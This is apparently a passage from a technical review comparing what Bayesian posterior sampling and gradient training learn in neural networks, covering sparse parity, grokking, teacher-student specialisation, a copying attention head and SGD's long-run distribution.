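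The gradient contains information about the relevant inputs from the start. Barak and colleagues show this for a single ReLU neuron with all its weights equal to 1. The size of the gradient on a relevant input's weight depends on the correlation between a majority vote of all inputs and the product of the other k − 1 relevant inputs. For an irrelevant input, the product has k + 1 factors and the correlation is smaller. With d = 35 inputs, of which k = 4 are relevant, their formulas give a gradient of about 0.0021 on each relevant weight and 0.0002 on each irrelevant one. Detecting this difference above sampling noise in a single gradient takes on the order of 100,000 examples, but SGD can accumulate it over many steps while the error barely changes.

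Low-temperature Langevin sampling follows the same gradients, so it probably benefits from the same signal. Barak and colleagues give Langevin dynamics as an example of blind search, but this is accurate only when the noise overwhelms the gradient.

SGD can also learn sparse parity from a small, fixed training set. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons and weight decay on 1,000 examples of a parity with 40 inputs, three of them relevant. The networks first fitted the training set while test accuracy stayed near chance, and then test accuracy rose abruptly to 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking, and *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) still uses sparse parity to study it.

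Merrill and colleagues then removed the neurons with the smallest input weights as long as the predictions stayed the same. Six neurons remained in three of the five runs, and eight in the other two. They built parity networks of both sizes by hand and suggest that SGD finds variants of these.

| | Langevin sampling (Göring and colleagues) | SGD (Merrill and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant inputs | 4 of 35 | 3 of 40 |
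| Possible sets of inputs | 52,360 | 9,880 |
| Hidden neurons | 512 | 1,000 |
| Training examples | more than 100; 1,000 is enough | 1,000 is enough |
| Neurons that carry the solution | 9 | 6 to 8 |
| Remaining neurons | close to the prior | most shrink towards zero |

Posterior sampling and gradient training both pick out the relevant inputs and use roughly as many neurons as a hand-built solution, with far fewer examples than a fixed kernel needs. They differ most clearly in the remaining neurons, which keep their prior size in the posterior but shrink under weight decay, like the silent ReLU neurons in mean-field scaling. Two networks could therefore contain the same parity circuit and still have different hidden-layer kernels.

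The comparison is indirect because the tasks, losses and architectures differ. Göring and colleagues' network has no bias terms (constants added before the activation function), so it cannot represent Merrill and colleagues' task, a product of three inputs. Without biases, the difference between a ReLU network's outputs on x and −x is linear in x, which is not true of such a product. Training the same 512-neuron network with SGD on the four-input task, with the same training sets, would show whether SGD and posterior sampling need the same number of examples.

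Width may affect SGD and the posterior differently. Edelman and colleagues found that wider networks trained with SGD learned parities from fewer examples. A larger set of random neurons is more likely to include some whose starting weights already favour the relevant inputs, and these "lottery ticket" neurons need less data. The posterior does not depend on starting weights, and in standard scaling with a fixed training set, widening the network eventually removes the posterior's feature learning. Differences in initialisation and learning rate may account for part of this contrast, so it also needs a test on matched networks.

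### Grokking as a transition in the posterior

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) propose in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* that a sudden change in the posterior underlies grokking. In a first-order transition, −log p has two separate minima, and which one is deeper switches as conditions change. The most probable state therefore jumps from one minimum to the other, as when water boils, instead of changing gradually.

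Rubin and colleagues' main example is a target with a linear and a cubic part, both along one hidden direction in a 150-dimensional input space. They sampled networks of 700 neurons with Langevin dynamics on 3,000 examples. When they lowered the noise variance below about 0.18, the networks began to learn the cubic part, and some neurons moved to a second minimum aligned with the hidden direction while the others stayed around zero. Parity networks have the same mixture of specialised and unspecialised neurons. A fixed kernel would need about half a million examples to learn the cubic part. Rubin and colleagues suggest that the network first finds the direction from the easy linear part and then uses it to learn the cubic part.

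Narrowing the network had a similar effect. With 600 examples, networks of 2,800 neurons did not learn the cubic part, but networks of 700 did, and their test loss dropped sharply after a long plateau.

All of these networks were sampled with Langevin dynamics, so the experiments do not show that ordinary training passes through the same transition. The only link to ordinary training is a second example, addition modulo a prime number, where the predicted weights have the same cosine shapes that Andrey Gromov reported in trained networks in 2023. However, the calculation uses the complete addition table as training data, so there are no unseen examples on which generalisation could lag behind training performance.

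Even the type of transition is in dispute. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) cites a rival account in which grokking is a slow, glass-like relaxation with no phase transition, and argues that delayed generalisation alone cannot show which account is right. Barak and colleagues' results suggest a third possibility for SGD. It may make steady progress on the relevant weights all along, with no barrier to cross, and still produce the same plateau and sudden drop in test error as a sampler stuck in the shallower of two minima until noise carries it over a barrier.

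## Teacher and student networks under Monte Carlo and Adam

The parity experiments did not settle whether a chain's features are a property of the posterior or a result of the path the chain took. Starting chains at a known good solution can distinguish the two. In teacher-student experiments, a teacher network with random weights labels random inputs, and a student network of the same shape learns from those labels, so the teacher's weights provide such a solution.

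Barbier, Camilli and three other physicists published three papers on this design in 2025. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* predicts a sudden change in what a student with one hidden layer learns as the amount of data grows. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* reports that this change breaks up into a series of smaller ones when some of the teacher's neurons matter more than others. The longest paper, *Statistical physics of deep learning*, extends the theory to deeper networks and contains the most detailed tests with HMC and Adam.

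### Why the posterior average is the best predictor

A teacher with one hidden layer computes

f(x) = (1/√N) Σᵢ vᵢσ(wᵢ·x/√d)

where d is the number of inputs, σ is the activation function, wᵢ holds the input weights of neuron i, and vᵢ is its output weight, or readout. The labels are these outputs plus Gaussian noise of variance T. The student's prior is the distribution that produced the teacher's weights, and its temperature is the true noise variance.

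The posterior is then exactly the distribution of possible teachers given the data. The mean of a distribution has the smallest expected squared distance from a random draw, so no algorithm can have a lower expected squared error than the posterior average.

A single posterior sample has twice the expected squared error of the posterior average. On any test input, the sample's output and the teacher's are independent draws from the same distribution. If that distribution has variance V, the expected squared difference between the two outputs is 2V, while the teacher's expected squared distance from the distribution's mean is V. Barbier and colleagues therefore estimate the optimal error as half the error of one sample, leaving out the unpredictable label noise.

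### Why the number of examples grows as d²

The teacher's output is the sum of a linear part, a quadratic part and higher-order parts. The table shows how many numbers it takes to specify each part when d = 150 and N = 75, and how much of the output's variance each part contributes if the readouts average zero.

| Part of the target | Numbers that specify it | Share of variance, ReLU | Share of variance, tanh(2x) |
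|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 150 | 73% | 84% |
| Quadratic | 11,325 | 23% | 0% |
| Cubic and higher | over 570,000 | 3% | 16% |
| The whole target, through the teacher's weights | 11,325 | 100% | 100% |

If P grows only in proportion to d, the student can learn only the linear part. If P is of order d², there are about as many examples as weights. The student can then also learn the quadratic part, but it has far too few examples to learn the cubic part term by term. To learn the higher parts, it must find the teacher's weights, which determine all of them. Good predictions are therefore evidence of feature learning, as with sparse parity.

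### The universal and the specialised solution

Barbier and colleagues find two main kinds of solution. In the universal solution, the student learns the linear and quadratic parts and treats the rest as noise, and no student neuron resembles a teacher neuron. This solution is called universal because its error is the same whether the teacher's hidden weights are Gaussian or take only the values +1 and −1. In the specialised solution, student neurons align with individual teacher neurons, and the student also learns the higher-degree parts.

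The papers are inconsistent about whether the universal solution beats kernel regression. According to one caption, its error equals that of an optimally regularised kernel, but according to the text, it outperforms kernel regression. This is probably because the result depends on the activation function. With tanh(2x), which has no quadratic part, the universal solution is the best linear fit, and a well-tuned kernel can match it. With ReLU, the solution also uses the known spread of eigenvalues in the teacher's quadratic part, which ordinary kernel regression does not use. The hidden weights adapt to the task in this case, so the universal solution involves some feature learning.

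With ReLU neurons, N = d/2 and almost noiseless labels (T = 0.0001), the specialised solution replaces the universal one at P = 0.22d² if all readouts equal 1. This threshold falls to 0.12d² if the readouts are random signs and to 0.02d² if they are Gaussian. At P = 5d², the universal solution has an error of about 0.012, while the optimal error is about 0.00001.

Specialisation can't occur if the activation function is purely quadratic and the weights are Gaussian, because rotating the neurons then leaves the output unchanged, as in Martin and colleagues' quadratic networks.

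The theory uses the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from the physics of disordered magnets. The theory's predictions agree closely with most of the simulations, and Barbier and colleagues partially prove it for a class of activation functions without a quadratic part. But for narrow, purely quadratic networks, their numerical solution appears to predict specialisation where a rigorous result rules it out. They suspect numerical error, because the two candidate solutions differ by at most about 1% in the quantity that decides between them.

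### How specialisation spreads

A teacher neuron with a large readout affects the labels more, so the student needs fewer examples to find it. In one experiment with tanh neurons and T = 0.1, the readouts were ±1.34 and ±0.45. The neurons with the larger readouts aligned first, and the others aligned only at about P = 5d², with a much smaller drop in error. With Gaussian readouts, alignment spreads continuously from neurons with the largest readouts to those with smaller ones, and neurons with readouts near zero stay unaligned even with large datasets.

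In networks with two hidden layers, the first layer specialises before the second. In the theory, the second layer can't align while the first has no alignment. With Gaussian readouts, N = d/2 in both layers and T = 0.2, the second layer starts to align at about P = 2.8d². Its alignment begins with the weights that connect the most influential neurons of the two layers. The student can learn part of the product of the two weight matrices before it learns the second matrix.

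For three or more hidden layers, Barbier and colleagues remove the linear and quadratic parts of the activation function to keep the theory tractable. All layers then begin to specialise at the same number of examples, but deeper layers align less closely, and deeper teachers require more examples per layer. These results describe how the posterior changes as the dataset grows, not the order in which layers change during training.

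### Chains that start at the answer

The paper's main figure shows sampled networks with d = 150 and N = 75 reaching the optimal error, much better than a tuned regression on 33,750 fixed random features. Every HMC chain in the figure started close to the teacher's weights. The results therefore show that the posterior contains networks with optimal error near the teacher, but they don't show that a chain could find them from a random start.

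Informed starts can still show where the posterior's probability lies, because a chain may leave its starting point. With equal readouts, P = d² and T = 0.1, a chain that started exactly at the teacher's weights lost its alignment with individual neurons and settled at the universal solution. With Gaussian readouts and P = 3d², the alignment survived. The two runs differed in both the readouts and the number of examples, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either.

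A chain that stays where it started is weaker evidence about which solution has more posterior probability than a chain that leaves. For some dataset sizes, the specialised solution is metastable, so a chain that starts at the teacher remains there even though most of the posterior probability belongs to the universal solution. Barbier and colleagues use their theory to calculate which solution has more probability, which they could not have learned from a chain alone.

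### Random starts and the plateau

From random weights, HMC quickly reaches the error of the universal solution and then stalls. Small networks eventually approach the specialised solution, but the plateau lengthens rapidly as d grows. Adam follows the same pattern. With ReLU neurons, equal readouts and P = 5d², it takes roughly 10,000 to 100,000 updates to specialise when the student's readouts are fixed at the correct values, and at least ten times as many when the readouts are learned. The number of examples is more than twenty times the threshold of 0.22d², so a shortage of data doesn't explain the delay.

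To measure how the escape time depends on d, Barbier and colleagues recorded when each run first did clearly better than the universal solution. For Adam, they chose the fastest batch size at each d. The HMC runs used a different activation function, with a quadratic and a cubic part. They had P = d² and lasted up to 4,000 iterations of ten gradient steps each. Barbier and colleagues then fitted an exponential and a power law to the escape times. The table gives the misfit (χ²) across three definitions of escape, where smaller values mean better fits.

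| Teacher's readouts | Adam, exponential | Adam, power law | HMC, exponential | HMC, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 5.6–21.1 | 26.5–61.1 | 1.1–2.2 | 6.4–8.0 |
| Random signs | 4.5–12.7 | 12.0–17.4 | 1.7–2.1 | 7.7–8.6 |
| Uniform | 1.4–5.1 | 3.8–8.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Gaussian | 0.8–3.0 | 0.6–2.3 | 0.3–0.7 | 0.4–0.6 |

For discrete readouts, the exponential fits better in every case. For Gaussian readouts, the two fits are about equally good, so the escape time may grow much more slowly. Uniform readouts are also continuous, but the exponential fits better for two of the three definitions, so the evidence doesn't establish that continuous readouts in general make the task easy. All of these times come from networks small enough to escape during the run, and the trend could change at larger d.

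The headline figure used Gaussian readouts, so its task is one for which the difficulty of a random start remains unresolved.

The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a simpler MCMC method that proposes small random changes, did worse on teachers whose hidden weights are all +1 or −1. It specialised only when it started from the teacher's weights. From random weights, it could get stuck at a higher error than that of the universal solution, which a specially designed algorithm, GAMP-RIE, reaches efficiently.

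### Why a little alignment doesn't help

For tanh(2x) with equal readouts, the theory of Barbier and colleagues is simple enough to show what holds a chain back. Let every student neuron have overlap ρ with its teacher neuron, where 0 means unrelated weights and 1 means identical ones. Alignment leaves the weights less freedom, which costs −½[ρ + ln(1 − ρ)] of log-probability per weight. It also improves the fit, which gains

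(P/2Nd) ln[(T + g(1))/(T + g(1) − g(ρ))]

per weight. Here g(ρ) measures how much of the cubic and higher parts the student captures, and g(1) = 0.103 is their total variance. For small ρ, g grows as ρ³. With N = d/2, P = 2.5d² and T = 0.1, the formulas give the following balance.

| Overlap ρ | Cost per weight | Gain per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| 0.4 | 0.055 | 0.053 |
| 0.6 | 0.158 | 0.197 |
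| 0.9 | 0.701 | 0.974 |

Below an overlap ρ of about 0.4, the penalty for alignment exceeds the benefit, because the penalty grows as ρ² and the benefit only as ρ³. A randomly initialised chain starts with overlaps near zero, so it must cross a barrier to reach full alignment, even though full alignment is far more probable. By the same formulas, the specialised solution has most of the probability once P reaches about 1.8d².

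Each neuron has d input weights, so the barrier for a single neuron grows in proportion to d. The time to cross it by chance grows exponentially with d, consistent with the measured escape times. A neuron's gain from alignment scales with v², where v is its readout, so the barrier is lower for the few neurons with large Gaussian readouts. The calculation applies to sampling and doesn't directly explain why Adam stalls, because the Adam runs had no weight decay and hence no prior term.

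### Does Adam behave like a sampler?

On the ReLU task with equal readouts, Adam plateaus at twice the universal error, which is exactly the error expected of a single HMC sample from the metastable state. Wider students do better. With a teacher of 100 neurons, an Adam-trained student of 500 neurons matched the average of five HMC samples, whose error is 1.2 times the universal error. Barbier and colleagues suggest that Adam in effect draws five independent samples and combines them in one network. They interpret the plateaus as evidence that Adam samples the posterior as well as it can in a feasible number of steps.

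The evidence for this interpretation is the error on new inputs, not a comparison of hidden layers. The match also depends on the activation function. With tanh(2x), Adam's error plateaus near the universal error, at about half the error of a single HMC sample. Barbier and colleagues attribute this to the activation's missing quadratic part. The student then behaves like a linear model, for which a good optimiser can match the Bayesian average with one set of weights.

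HMC and Adam differ more in networks with two hidden layers. At P = 4d² with equal readouts, HMC from a random start became stuck in a partly specialised state, with only the first layer aligned. It began to approach the fully specialised solution only at d = 50. As d grew, Adam stalled at the universal error, which is higher than that of the partly specialised state. HMC therefore appears to have learned features that Adam did not, the reverse of the usual worry that posteriors miss features that gradient training learns.

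However, HMC and Adam ran under different conditions. HMC used the teacher's readouts and labels with noise variance 0.2, while Adam learned the readouts from labels with noise variance 0.0001. Running Adam with the readouts fixed to the teacher's, on the same labels as HMC, would show whether the optimiser causes the difference in results.

### What a chain can reach and what the posterior contains

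In these experiments, when d is large and the readouts are discrete, the exact posterior has different features from the samples a Monte Carlo chain produces in feasible time, so the two must be distinguished. The trained network resembles the chain's samples.

| With enough data for the specialised solution to dominate | Exact posterior | HMC from a random start | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, discrete readouts | neurons match the teacher's | stalls without specialising | stalls without specialising |
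| Two hidden layers, equal readouts | both layers match | first layer matches | stalls at the universal error |

On the task with one hidden layer, HMC and Adam both stall before specialising, and most of the posterior's probability lies in networks that neither method reaches. An experimenter who ran only these two methods might wrongly conclude that the posterior and the trained network learn the same features.

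Ordinary checks may not reveal that a chain is stuck. One check relies on a property of the exact posterior for this design: a sample must differ from the teacher by as much as two samples differ from each other. Barbier and colleagues found that relations of this kind also hold in the metastable state, so a stuck chain passes the check. The metastable chains in deep ReLU networks similarly passed the usual checks.

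Without a teacher, the obvious informed start for a Monte Carlo chain is a network already trained by an optimiser. Here, Adam would produce an unspecialised network, and a chain started there would face the same barrier.

### How far the result extends

The student in these experiments knows the teacher's architecture, weight distribution and noise level, which no practitioner would know. Barbier and colleagues relaxed some of these conditions. HMC reached the same plateau when it assumed Gaussian weights for a teacher with weights of ±1, and weight decay did not change Adam's overall behaviour. Making the student five times as wide as the teacher lowered Adam's plateau, but Adam still did not reach the specialised solution. In other settings, a posterior average based on wrong assumptions is not guaranteed to be the best predictor, so a trained network could beat it.

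They also replaced the random inputs with handwritten digits from MNIST, shrunk to 12 × 12 pixels. The theory still predicted the optimal error well, except when there were few examples. A few dominant patterns in the images may have caused that discrepancy. The labels still came from a random tanh network, so the student was not learning to recognise digits. The test supports the theory of the optimal error for realistic inputs, but it doesn't show whether real labels would make the specialised solution easier to find.

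The exponential delays may be specific to targets with many unrelated features. A random teacher has a number of independent features proportional to d, and its easily learned linear part gives only their weighted sum, which doesn't identify the direction of any single neuron. In Rubin and colleagues' cubic task, the linear part pointed to the only relevant direction. Sparse parity, which both Langevin sampling and SGD solved from random starts, has only a few relevant inputs. The experiments with random teachers can't show how common targets with many unrelated features are in practice.

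## A copying attention head sampled and trained with Adam

In the teacher-student experiments, most of the evidence about Adam was the trained networks' error on new inputs. An attention head, a standard component of language models, allows a more direct comparison because what it learns appears in a matrix that experimenters can read directly. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied a head that learns to copy the previous token. They predicted the matrix from the posterior, then measured it in networks sampled with Langevin dynamics and in networks trained with Adam.

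### Attention and copy heads

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. An attention head gives each position a weighted sum of the vectors at other positions. The weights form a matrix G, where G_ab is the weight on position b's vector in the sum for position a. In softmax attention, the usual kind, the head computes a score for each pair of positions, exponentiates the scores and divides each by the sum of its row, so the weights are positive and each row of G adds up to 1. Linear attention, which theorists often study because it is simpler, uses the scores themselves as weights, so the weights can be negative.

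A copy head attends to the previous position and supplies the first half of a circuit that *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again. At "Lovelace", the copy head records that the previous token was "Ada". At the second "Ada", an induction head in a later layer uses that record to attend to "Lovelace" and makes it more likely as the next token. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), induction heads appear abruptly during training, just as the model gets much better at using its context.

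Lavie and colleagues isolate the copying step. Their inputs are sequences of 25 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of five. The target at each position is the token before it, except at the first position, where it is the last token in the sequence. The network has one layer with one head.

### From 100 million weights to two numbers

Each token's vector has 10,000 entries, so the matrix that produces the attention scores has 100 million weights. Lavie and colleagues average over these weights and the output weights, which leaves a posterior over G alone. −log p is then a sum of two competing parts, as it is for the hidden-layer kernel in mean-field scaling. The prior part penalises attention patterns that random weights rarely produce. The data part measures how badly a linear readout recovers the targets from the head's output.

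The task treats all positions alike, so Lavie and colleagues assume that G combines just two patterns. For sequences of length n,

G_ab = u/n, plus c/√n if b is the position before a

Here u is the strength of uniform attention and c is the strength of copying. The factors n and √n give the two patterns the same total squared weight. For linear attention with the sizes above, the prior part is proportional to

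0.69u² + 0.28uc + 24c²

The penalty for copying is therefore about 35 times the penalty for uniform attention of equal strength, so more data is needed to make copying worthwhile. These coefficients are calculated with the paper's scale factors for the weights set to 1, a choice that reproduces its published thresholds for linear attention.

### A gradual shift and a jump

With very few training sequences, the most probable linear head has u = c = 0 and the network outputs zero. At about P = 23 sequences, u starts to grow continuously from zero, which physicists call a second-order transition. Near P = 322, the most probable head also starts to copy, and its attention shifts gradually from uniform to the previous token.

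This later change is a crossover, so it can be rapid but stays smooth however large the system is. Reversing the signs of u and c together leaves −log p unchanged, because the output weights can reverse too. The first transition fixes one of the two signs. Copying then grows from a state in which the sign is already fixed, so there is no second transition.

Softmax attention has no separate first stage. Its weights must add up to 1, so a head with no learned preference already attends uniformly. Only one number remains, the share A of attention that goes to the previous token, which is 1/25 for uniform attention. With the experimental settings and the same scale factors of 1, the theory gives, up to a constant,

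−log p = 375 × [0.96 ln²(24A/(1 − A)) − (2P/3)A²/(1 + (25A − 1)²/24 + 150/P)]

The first term penalises uneven attention, and the second rewards copying, more strongly as P grows. For some values of P, the expression has one minimum near uniform attention and another with more copying. The switch from the first to the second is a first-order transition, like the one Rubin and colleagues propose for grokking. Lavie and colleagues estimate that it occurs at P ≈ 300. Solving the formula numerically gives P ≈ 276, where A jumps from 6% to 19%.

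| Training sequences P | Linear attention | Softmax attention | Softmax share on previous token, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | no contribution | uniform | 4% |
| 100 | uniform | uniform | 4% |
| 300 | copying begins to appear | copying begins to appear | 22% |
| 800 | clear copying | clear copying | 36% |

Even at P = 800, the predicted softmax head spreads most of its attention over the 24 positions other than the previous token. Each of them gets less than 3%, so the previous token still stands out and the output weights can amplify the difference.

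The errors of a few simple predictors help to interpret the stages. A network that outputs all zeros has a squared error of 1 per token. Always predicting a probability of 1/5 for every token lowers the error to 0.8. Using the actual token frequencies in each sequence lowers it only a little further, to 0.77, while perfect copying lowers it to 0. Lavie and colleagues describe the first stage of linear attention as learning to use the frequencies in the sequence. On this task, however, nearly all of the possible gain at that stage comes from predicting the overall average of 1/5.

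### Two values for the first transition

The paper gives inconsistent values for the start of uniform attention in the linear head. In its theory section the transition is at P ≈ 23, but in its experimental section u departs from zero at P ≈ 100.

The rest of the paper supports the lower value. Inserting the listed settings into the formula gives 22.8. In the main figure, attention contributes nothing at P = 20, and P = 100 is described as already past the transition. According to an appendix, the attention pattern departs from zero at about P = 20. The experiments used only P = 20, 60 and 100, so they can't locate the transition precisely. The value of 100 may refer to the example that the paper uses to illustrate uniform attention.

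The theory also predicts that, for linear attention, the first threshold is proportional to the square of the vocabulary size, and the number of examples needed for copying grows as n^1.5 times the square root of the vocabulary size. For softmax attention, this number grows only as n ln² n. Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, studied a related task in which the answer depends on one token at a random location. They showed that with unlimited data, softmax attention reaches the lowest possible error, while linear attention cannot.

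For short sequences, the difference between the copying thresholds for linear and softmax attention is modest. With five tokens, the approximate formulas give thresholds of 322 (linear) and 252 (softmax) at n = 25, and about 2,660 and 1,850 at n = 100. Lavie and colleagues varied both sequence length and vocabulary size, and the measured changes in loss followed the predicted boundaries.

### Comparing the attention matrices

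Lavie and colleagues trained ten networks for each kind of attention at each of 14 training-set sizes from 1 to 800. Adam ran for up to 2,000 passes through the data with a learning rate of 0.00001. Langevin sampling then continued from Adam's solution with a step size of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, for up to 15,000 passes in total. The batch size was 1,000, larger than any of these training sets, so each step used the full gradient.

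They measured u and c in the resulting attention matrices. For softmax attention, the results from Adam and Langevin sampling almost coincide, and both follow the predicted jump. For linear attention, both follow the predicted growth of u and its later replacement by c, though the Langevin samples deviate for a while near the crossover.

They also checked how much of each full matrix the two patterns account for, using the matrix's size and direction. The patterns account for essentially all of it in softmax attention, under both Langevin sampling and Adam, and in linear attention under Adam once attention becomes active. Langevin samples of linear heads contain other patterns between P = 300 and 600, but the two main patterns still account for more than 80%. Lavie and colleagues attribute the other patterns to large fluctuations as the uniform solution becomes unstable.

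This is stronger evidence of shared features than a match in test error, because the sampled and trained networks use the same internal mechanism, with similar strength, at the same amounts of data. Their individual weights may still differ, since many settings of the 100 million weights produce the same attention matrix.

The Langevin results are not independent of Adam's, however, because every chain started from an Adam solution and may have kept its features. Given the listed settings, the influence of the starting values on the attention and output weights should fade over about 3,300 steps in directions that the data do not constrain. The longest runs last about four times that long, which is enough to explore the area around a minimum but not to cross a high barrier to another one.

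### The Adam runs that the comparison leaves out

With linear attention, Adam's runs fell into two clusters with different test losses. Lavie and colleagues kept only the runs in the lower-loss cluster, which they identify with the global minimum. They plot the individual runs but do not report the number or share they discarded. With softmax attention, all runs reached the global minimum, so they discarded none.

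They stress that they selected runs by loss, without looking at u and c or at agreement with the theory. This rules out deliberately selecting runs that match the theory. But in the theory, u and c determine the loss, so choosing the low-loss cluster also tends to choose the predicted attention pattern.

The formula for linear attention suggests that the other cluster may be a worse minimum of −log p, which exists at large P where u and c have opposite signs and the two patterns partly cancel. At P = 800, this minimum is about 1,200 higher than the better one, so the posterior gives it practically no probability. An Adam run that ends there has learned to copy, but with an attention matrix that is very unlikely under the posterior.

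The comparison for linear attention supports the claim that Adam's attention matrix matches the posterior's when Adam reaches the best minimum. Without knowing what share of Adam runs was discarded, a reader can't tell how well the posterior predicts a typical run.

The softmax result needs no such condition, but it is a limited test of whether Adam can escape a poor minimum. The formula above has both minima only between about P = 265 and 295, and 275 is the only size in the experiment within that range. At 250 only the nearly uniform solution exists, and at 300 only the copying one, so Adam had no wrong minimum to get stuck in at those sizes, at least in this one-number description.

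### Noise to zero and time to infinity

As in the two-weight network, a Langevin chain can take a very long time to cross a barrier. *Kramers' law* (Berglund, 2011) reviews the proofs that the average crossing time grows as exp(barrier height/T) when the noise is small. The curvature of the landscape affects only the factor in front of the exponential.

Suppose a landscape has two equally wide minima, one deeper than the other by 0.1, and a chain starts in the shallower one, behind a barrier of height 1. At T = 0.01, the deeper minimum holds nearly all the probability, but the chain takes a time of order e¹⁰⁰ to escape the shallower one.

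If time goes to infinity before the noise goes to zero, the chain eventually crosses the barrier, and lowering the noise afterwards concentrates all the probability in the deeper minimum. This order of limits corresponds to the posterior at very low temperature. If the noise goes to zero first, the time needed to cross the barrier becomes infinite and the chain stays in the shallower minimum, which corresponds to gradient flow run to the end.

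The theory of Lavie and colleagues describes the first order of limits, while training with Adam corresponds to the second. The two orders agree if every run reaches the deepest minimum. Lavie and colleagues acknowledge that, for linear attention, they get this agreement by filtering out the runs that got stuck.

### Removing the noise but keeping weight decay

The weight decay rate in Langevin sampling is the ratio of temperature to prior variance, so with a fixed prior the decay vanishes along with the noise as the temperature falls to zero. Lavie and colleagues divide both the temperature and the prior variances of the attention and output weights by the same number χ, set to 30 in the experiments. This reduces the noise but leaves the decay rate on these weights unchanged. As χ grows, Langevin sampling turns into gradient flow with weight decay.

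The same scaling multiplies −log p by χ, which makes the posterior over G sharply peaked. A single sample therefore has almost the same attention matrix as the most probable state, so that state can reasonably be compared with a single trained network.

The choice of posterior therefore accounts for part of the agreement between the procedures. A posterior with a fixed prior can have different features, as it did in the weakly feature-learning linear network with mean-field scaling. The experiments still test the agreement, because Adam is not gradient flow and stops after a finite time. The listed settings do not include a weight decay rate for Adam, so it is unclear how closely its training matched the theory's assumptions.

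### Approximations and the step to language models

The calculation takes the size of the token vectors to infinity and then assumes long sequences. It also replaces sums over the training set with averages over all possible sequences. Lavie and colleagues state that this replacement is valid when the noise variance is much larger than the total squared error on a sequence. In the experiments, the noise parameter is 30 and uniform attention leaves an error of about 19 per sequence, so the condition holds only loosely before copying begins. The close match with the measured matrices suggests that the approximation works better here than the condition implies. Lavie and colleagues also fitted three coefficients in the prior part to numerical results rather than deriving them.

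The task is much simpler than language modelling. The network receives the previous token as an explicit target at every position, whereas a language model learns to predict the next token and develops a copy head only because later layers can use it. Lavie and colleagues say the natural next step is a two-layer network in which a copy head feeds an induction head. They have formulated a version of the theory for several layers of linear attention but have not solved it for this case.

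*Phase Transitions in Attention* trains a separate network for each dataset size P and compares the final states, whereas the transition seen in language models occurs as a single network trains. The paper argues that a first-order transition gives no warning in observable quantities before copying appears. That conclusion is about increasing the dataset size, and it doesn't automatically apply to a single training run.

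*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a small network with 19 numbers and finds that three of them are enough to form an induction head during training, a reduction much like the one to u and c. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) finds that batch size and context length predict when induction heads form in language models, regardless of model size. The posterior does not depend on batch size, so a theory of the posterior alone cannot explain why batch size predicts the timing.

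How abruptly attention changes during training also varies between models. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked the formation of induction circuits and the later growth of attention to the start-of-text token in three models with about a billion weights. This growth was sharp in one model and gradual in the other two, depending on the combination of architecture and training data. Softmax attention alone therefore does not guarantee a sudden change during training, even though it produces a first-order transition in the posterior for the copying task.

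## What SGD samples, tested on a toy model of superposition

At a constant learning rate, mini-batch noise keeps moving the weights, so SGD has a long-run distribution, as Langevin sampling does. SGD's distribution differs from the posterior that Langevin sampling targets, because mini-batch noise, unlike Langevin noise, is stronger in some directions and regions of weight space than in others. Training for long enough is therefore not a way to sample from the posterior.

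### A different temperature in each direction

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, calculated the long-run distribution of SGD around a single minimum. They assumed small steps, Gaussian gradient noise with constant covariance, and a loss that rises quadratically in every direction. In the simplest case, the noise and the curvature have the same principal directions. SGD's spread along direction i then equals that of a posterior at temperature

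Tᵢ = nηcᵢ/(2B)

Here n is the number of training examples (P in earlier sections), η is the learning rate for the average loss per example, B is the batch size, and cᵢ is the variance across examples of the gradient along direction i.

Suppose n = 50,000, η = 0.01 and B = 100. A direction with cᵢ = 1 then has a temperature of 2.5, while one with cᵢ = 0.01 has a temperature of 0.025. The Bayesian posterior has a temperature of 1 in every direction, so SGD is too warm in the first direction and much too cold in the second, and no single learning rate can correct both. The best single learning rate makes the average temperature 1, which here gives temperatures of 1.98 and 0.02 in the two directions. Momentum changes the overall scale of the distribution but not its shape.

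Mandt and colleagues also showed that dividing each step by the noise variance in its direction would produce exact posterior samples. Adam divides by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, and near a minimum this square root is roughly proportional to √cᵢ. If the two directions above are individual weights, their temperatures under Adam differ by a factor of about 10 instead of 100. This estimate treats Adam's running averages as constant.

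The theory worked well for linear and logistic regression, where a quadratic minimum is realistic. In neural networks, the loss is flat in many directions, so the assumption of curvature in every direction fails. The result also describes only the last of three training phases, after an initial search and a fairly direct descent, and training may stop before that phase begins. Even in that phase, it covers only a single basin, because high barriers make escape extremely slow. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) still uses the approximation to treat SGD as a sampler, provided that batches are much smaller than the dataset and the noise changes slowly with the weights.

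### Noise that changes the preferred solutions

Unequal noise can also change which weights are most probable. In *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) proved that SGD's long-run distribution follows the loss only if the noise is equally strong in all directions. Otherwise it follows a different function, whose minima may differ from those of the loss. In small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR images, they found noise in only about 0.3 to 2% of directions.

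The density of the weights also depends on how the noise varies from place to place. Where the loss is flat, their equation makes the density inversely proportional to the noise variance, so a region with half the variance has twice the density. In their experiments, however, the noise spectrum hardly changed between 20% and 100% of the way through training, so differences in noise between directions probably mattered more than differences between places.

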